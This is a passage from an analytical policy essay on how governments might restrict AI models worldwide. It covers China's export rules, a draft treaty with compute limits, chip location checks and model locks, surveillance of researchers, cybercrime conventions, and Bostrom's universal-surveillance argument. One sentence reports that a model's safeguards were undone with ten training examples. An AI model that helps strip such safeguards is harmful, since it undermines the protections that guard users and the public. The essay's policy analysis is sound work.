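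Lawyers writing on Mondaq say that officials have so far judged each case separately and have not published the outcomes. They think officials may also consider things other than the technology, including a company's fame and its influence on public opinion. A developer whose model gives answers the government dislikes might therefore be refused on security grounds, with no published standard to appeal to. The American judges who struck down the encryption rules in Bernstein's case objected to similar discretion. There is no public evidence that China has blocked a model's export for political reasons, but unpublished refusals would leave little evidence.

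Webster's argument is also a partial defence of the draft. He believes the government could already stop any Chinese company from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means", and that it let DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot publish because it judged the risk acceptable. If so, the draft adds little to officials' power, and its written thresholds and deadlines would at least give companies some idea of what to expect. The threshold of 2 trillion parameters is clear, but the ranking test and the ministry's right to add new reasons for registration at any time make the rules harder to predict.

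The government's control over its citizens also helps explain why it has tolerated open models. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents with AI, because people in China must pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance to get online and reach a large audience. He adds that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. If he is right, Beijing can let model weights circulate because it already watches the people who might use them, through the Great Firewall and other systems. A democracy that copied the licences without the surveillance could stop a company from publishing just as well, but would have more reason to worry about the models it let through.

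## Worldwide enforcement: treaties, chips and general surveillance

China can stop Moonshot AI from publishing a model and the United States can make Anthropic switch one off, but neither government can do the same to a company in the other's territory. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing stronger models, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, they estimate that the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up.

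Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open Weight Paradox* (not the LessWrong essay of the same name) that a country which restricts models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards foreign providers, smuggled chips and unaudited tools. Some of his evidence is weak. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that staff were using AI tools their employer had forbidden, but the survey covered public AI services, not model files. His evidence on chips is stronger. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 data-centre chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each.

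Governments could try to close these gaps with treaties, with controls built into chips, or by watching people directly.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, because they fear it would wipe out humanity. Stopping downloads is a side issue for them, but their draft treaty describes worldwide enforcement in unusual detail. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a global moratorium and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

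The 2025 draft sorts AI training by the number of computing operations it takes.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, after seeing all the code and data |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

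The treaty's upper limit on training operations is a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export rules. DeepSeek used about three times the treaty's limit to train its V3 model, so the treaty would forbid companies from repeating training runs they have already done.

Governments would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared building where inspectors could watch it. States would have 120 days to find and register them all. The number 16 follows from the training limits. Running at half speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so reaching the lower limit takes them

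10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week.

Reaching the upper limit takes a hundred times as long, so someone with an undeclared cluster could train a small model in secret but would need about two years to train a forbidden one.

Under the draft treaty, any member state could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have 24 hours to open it. The inspection would need consensus in an Executive Council whose only founding members are the United States and China, so on a plain reading either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, gives states no right to refuse an inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has ever used the Convention's procedure. Both countries would also continue to spy on each other, and the draft forbids them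 to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of checking compliance.

Members would first impose sanctions and visa bans on a state that broke the rules. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never signed. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose a staged path that begins with hotlines and voluntary disclosure.

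### Released models and home computers

The draft counts between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit in mid-2025, and accepts that nobody can stop people from using those whose weights developers have released. Its limit on further training is meant only to prevent large modifications to these models.

That limit would do little to prevent misuse. According to Gomes, researchers showed in 2024 that they could undo a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to one open model and to one that customers could reach only through its developer's API. The treaty allows 10^22 operations without approval, far more than such a change needs.

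The authors also draw a line at home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor them, and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". To hold that line, however, they have to restrict research. By one estimate, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. If that went on, inspectors would have to lower the size of cluster they watch at the same rate:

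| Years after the treaty | Largest cluster it would be safe to ignore, in H100s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |

Within three years the limit would fall below the computing power of a single data-centre chip and approach that of home computers. The draft therefore bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and forbids states to fund, teach or publish it. In the United States, a ban on publishing would run into the rule against prior restraints.

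An earlier paper from the same institute is less firm about home computers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope to exempt them, unless strong models have already spread or dangerous AI comes to need very little computing power. The measures they list for those cases include limits on the sale of personal computers and gaming cards, and perhaps compulsory monitoring. They also warn that regulating dangerous AI after its release would take "much more invasive measures" and might be impossible. Critics of controls say much the same about leaked weights, although these researchers want much stricter controls than any government has proposed.

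### Watching the researchers

Enforcing a research ban requires monitoring researchers. The draft treaty provides for interviews, tracking of where people work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The proposal includes an estimate of around 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. Counting everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI would raise the number to millions or tens of millions, so the extent of the intrusion depends heavily on whom officials decide to monitor.

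Scher lists 28 ways of checking compliance. Many are ordinary, such as protected channels for whistleblowers and records that inspectors can ask to see. Others go a good deal further:

- Intelligence agencies would intercept the communications of high-risk researchers and look for payments for rented chips.
- Inspectors with a warrant, perhaps from an international judge, would search properties, files and computers.
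- High-risk researchers would have monitoring software on their work devices, and might have to work in secured rooms without their phones.
- Software would read every prompt and every answer on monitored chips, looking for forbidden research.
- Chips would refuse to run any model that was not on an approved list.

The fourth measure would affect far more people than the researchers, because most public use of AI runs on the kind of large cluster that inspectors would monitor. Scher suggests that software could do the reading and call in a person only when necessary. AI companies already scan their customers' requests for some kinds of misuse, but they would now have to prove to foreign inspectors that they scanned everything.

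He also mentions lie detectors, and thinks even an unreliable one could prompt a closer look. But with offenders so rare, it would mostly flag innocent people, as traffic monitoring does. If 50 of 50,000 monitored researchers broke the ban, a test that caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others would flag 40 offenders and about 5,000 innocent people.

Scher acknowledges the limits of enforcement. He cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations on fewer than eight H100s, a cluster small enough that he calls it "effectively undetectable". He has more confidence in the threat of prison as a deterrent, and guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he labels the figure speculative. He also expects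 AI systems to take over much of the research, which would make tracking people less useful and secret data centres more dangerous.

He writes that without proper safeguards, governments could use these methods for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. The draft treaty contains some protections, including a limit of 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country and asylum for whistleblowers, but it has no independent court where a researcher could contest being watched.

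### What nuclear inspectors count

The draft often cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. It spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on this work, about the value of the chips in the American smuggling case.

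Nuclear safeguards are cheap because inspectors mostly track a physical material. States declare how much uranium and plutonium they have and where it is, and inspectors measure and seal it. Chips resemble uranium in some ways, since very few companies can make advanced ones and large numbers of them use enough electricity to be noticed. This kind of accounting does not work for model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place and an inventory would not show that a copy had been taken.

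The cost of monitoring chips would depend on how many sites held them. One million H100s would take up 100 sites if each held 10,000, far fewer than the IAEA inspects, but 50,000 sites if each held 20. The draft therefore requires states to move small clusters into larger buildings, although the owners could keep using their chips remotely. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably would be too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 could be quite difficult.

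The nuclear record is also less reassuring than its low cost suggests. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it to do so. The IAEA learned of secret work in Iran and North Korea partly through other governments' intelligence. Four new nuclear states in more than half a century is a success by most standards, but the draft is based on the view that a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal. A government that only wanted to make dangerous models scarce could accept the IAEA's record.

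### The cybercrime conventions

States already cooperate against computer crime. The main agreement is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which about 80 states have joined, though not Russia or China. Members must outlaw hacking, computer fraud and certain other offences. They must also empower their police to preserve data, demand it from companies and, for serious offences, intercept messages. Members can request electronic evidence from one another through contact points that operate around the clock.

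Russia promoted an alternative at the United Nations, the Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it takes effect after 40 have ratified it. Its members would help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which the convention defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

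Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to that definition because each state writes its own criminal law. Some states imprison people for years for criticising the government or having same-sex relationships, and these states could ask other members for the records of people they accuse. Defenders of the convention point to its human rights clauses and to the right to refuse a request. The critics reply that these safeguards depend largely on the domestic law of the states they are supposed to restrain. The Budapest Convention also allows cooperation on electronic evidence of crimes in general, so the critics are objecting as much to the new partners as to the text.

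Neither agreement makes it an offence to copy an AI model. The Budapest Convention does cover tools designed mainly for hacking, but a general-purpose model would rarely fit that description. The UN convention could still apply if a country passed its own ban. Senator Hawley's 2025 bill relied on penalties of up to 20 years, far above the convention's four-year threshold, so a country with a similar law could ask other members for the records of somebody who had downloaded a Chinese model. Those members could decline if downloading was legal in their own countries. The conventions help a state pursue a suspect abroad whom it has already identified, but they do not require anyone to look for copies.

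### Location checks and locked models

Barnett and colleagues rated possible measures by whether the technology was ready in mid-2025. A rating of "high" means that no technical obstacle remains, though legal and political obstacles may remain.

| Measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip sales through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Limiting the release of open models | High |
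| Tracking key researchers | High |
| Location checks built into chips | Low |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip could be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that its maker built in and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds. The owner cannot speed up the reply, but could extract the key and put it in a machine in Singapore, so the check depends on how well the chip resists tampering.

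The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before export and make sellers report chips found in the wrong place. Congress had not passed it by the end of November 2026.

Nvidia objected in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips neither have nor should have back doors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The comparison fits a kill switch controlled by a government, but it fits a location check less well, since that reveals only where a chip is, not the data on it. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese regulators had just summoned it over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that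 customers could choose to install.

To lock a model to particular hardware, the developer encrypts the weights and gives the key only to chips that can prove what they are and which software they are running. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the chip's owner cannot read. With such a lock, Meta could have let approved researchers run LLaMA in 2023 without giving them a copy that worked on other chips.

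Today's protected areas are mostly in ordinary processors. Gomes cites tests in which graphics chips ran models about 12 times as fast on average, so for now the method suits small models best. It also cannot help with open weights, because a developer who locks a model has not released it in the usual sense.

A government could instead require chips to reject certain models. People could evade a list of banned models by disguising the weights, as they could with a scanner. A list of approved models would be harder to evade, but anyone who trained or altered a model would need official permission to run it. Scher points out that the nearest precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor record.

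### Identity checks on cloud customers

People who cannot buy chips can rent them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. Companies would have had to collect information from every customer to establish who was foreign, the same difficulty Anthropic faced in June 2026. But a cloud company could limit strict checks to customers who rent hundreds of chips, and most of those are businesses that already sign contracts.

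The Remote Access Security Act, which still needs the Senate's approval, would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a Chinese company that cannot buy certain American chips uses the internet to access them in another country.

Identity checks show who is renting a machine but not what they do with it. They would make it harder for a sanctioned laboratory to train its next model but would do little to stop a criminal who used a shell company to rent one server for a weekend. Gomes reports one count in which 39 countries had public cloud regions and 30 of those countries offered the graphics chips used for AI. Cooperation among 30 governments is a more realistic aim than cooperation among nearly 200, though a customer could avoid the checks by renting in any one of the 30 that refused to take part.

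### Who may switch a chip off

Gomes favours building controls into chips but accepts that governments could use them to spy on legitimate research or to deny computing power to opponents and to competitors of favoured firms. He cites the researcher Jai Vipra, who expects such powers to be extended to other purposes, as surveillance powers often are. He begins with three fairly mild rules. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, the most capable models would be tied to registered machines, and chips would check in periodically with a licensing authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some abilities but not shut down.

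He adds four safeguards:

- Nobody could slow or disable a chip unless several independent parties signed the order, in the way that more than one person must authorise the use of a nuclear weapon.
- A tamper-evident log would record every licence, check and penalty, and independent auditors could read it.
- The rules would expire unless governments renewed them.
- Civil-society groups would have formal seats in the oversight body, with access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions.

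Requiring several signatures would protect people only if the signatories had different interests. Two allied governments might each sign whatever the other wanted, as they might have done with Apple's list of banned images. Scher and colleagues mention a version for rivals, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's clusters. That might deter cheating, but it would also give each side, and anyone who hacked either side, a way to cripple the other's economy. The expiry rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on trusting whoever holds the keys.

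### Where chip controls replace traffic monitoring

Chip controls can replace traffic monitoring when a model is too large for an unregistered machine. The draft treaty counts memory as well as speed, and the largest cluster it leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3's published files total 1,560 gigabytes, so the model would not fit. Officials could let the files circulate freely and concentrate on the machines that run them. The rule would have small gaps, since an owner could compress K3 further, or keep part of it in ordinary memory and accept slow answers.

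A 15-gigabyte model would fit on such a cluster 85 times over, but it also runs on one gaming card, so no chip proposal with a threshold that spares hobbyists would affect it. To cover it, a government would have to put controls into gaming cards and laptops and wait years for people to replace the old ones. Gomes argues that controls on new chips are worthwhile even while old ones remain in use, and compares them with the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol. That argument is reasonable for data centres, which replace their chips every few years, but less convincing for small models, because the cards that run them are already in people's homes.

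### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

If controls on chips cannot contain a technology that runs on ordinary equipment, a state might try to watch the people who use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

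Bostrom's main example is a world in which physicists in the 1930s found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. Almost anyone could then destroy a city. Among billions of people a few would want to, and the police would usually arrive too late. He thinks humanity was lucky that a real nuclear bomb needs materials that are hard to produce.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of inventions will make such devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what they are determined to do. Countries cannot reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom considers slowing dangerous research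 and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough. That leaves much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global government.

To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The device sends encrypted video and sound to computers that interpret them in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other staff watch the officers for abuse.

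Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone for less than 1 percent of world economic output. For today's 8 billion people, it would cost $1.1 trillion a year, or about 1 percent. The $140 is an assumption about future prices. Staffing would not obviously make the system unaffordable. If the software referred one wearer in a thousand to an officer each day and each review took five minutes, the work would take about 83,000 officers on eight-hour shifts. Officials would then be watching 8 million people every day, nearly all of them innocent.

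Bostrom does not call for anyone to build this, and the names he gives the device and its "patriot monitoring stations" sound satirical. He says he is not arguing that the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that a general ability to survive black balls would require surveillance and global government on something like this scale, and that this counts in their favour, though other considerations might outweigh it. He recognises that a tyrant could take over such a system.

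His argument applies to AI models only if one of them would let a single person devastate civilisation, and no published model is known to come close. A model that helps criminals break into banks is a serious problem, but societies survive such crime without watching everyone all the time.

### Abuse and lock-in

Critics first object that the people in charge would abuse the system. Bostrom proposes requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone sees a recording, and letting officials see only what they need. Such rules work as long as somebody can enforce them against the government. The record of much smaller systems is not encouraging. Italy first required internet providers to block pirate football, then extended the requirement to foreign directory and VPN companies within about two years.

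The deeper objection is that a bad government with these powers might never fall. The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), more than a decade before Bostrom's article. He observed that totalitarian states have tended to weaken when a leader died, or when the ruling class saw that freer countries were doing better. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and better surveillance would make opposition within the elite easier to find. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand years or more. If that guess is roughly right, the risk of permanent tyranny is comparable to that of the disasters surveillance is supposed to prevent.

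Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on whether universal surveillance would reduce the danger of a black ball by more than it would increase the danger of permanent tyranny. He does not try to settle this, and nobody can estimate either probability well. One reason to wait is that a state can usually build surveillance later if a threat appears, while people living under a perfect surveillance state may be unable to dismantle it. Bostrom replies that some black balls would leave no time to build the system, so it would have to exist already.

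Scher and colleagues respond similarly to the charge of authoritarianism. They accept that governments could misuse centralised chips and lists of researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon but weak for a government worried about hacking tools.

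Their draft would also be difficult to undo. It has no end date. The Executive Council's members could amend it for everyone by agreeing among themselves, while other states could only make recommendations. A state that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence.
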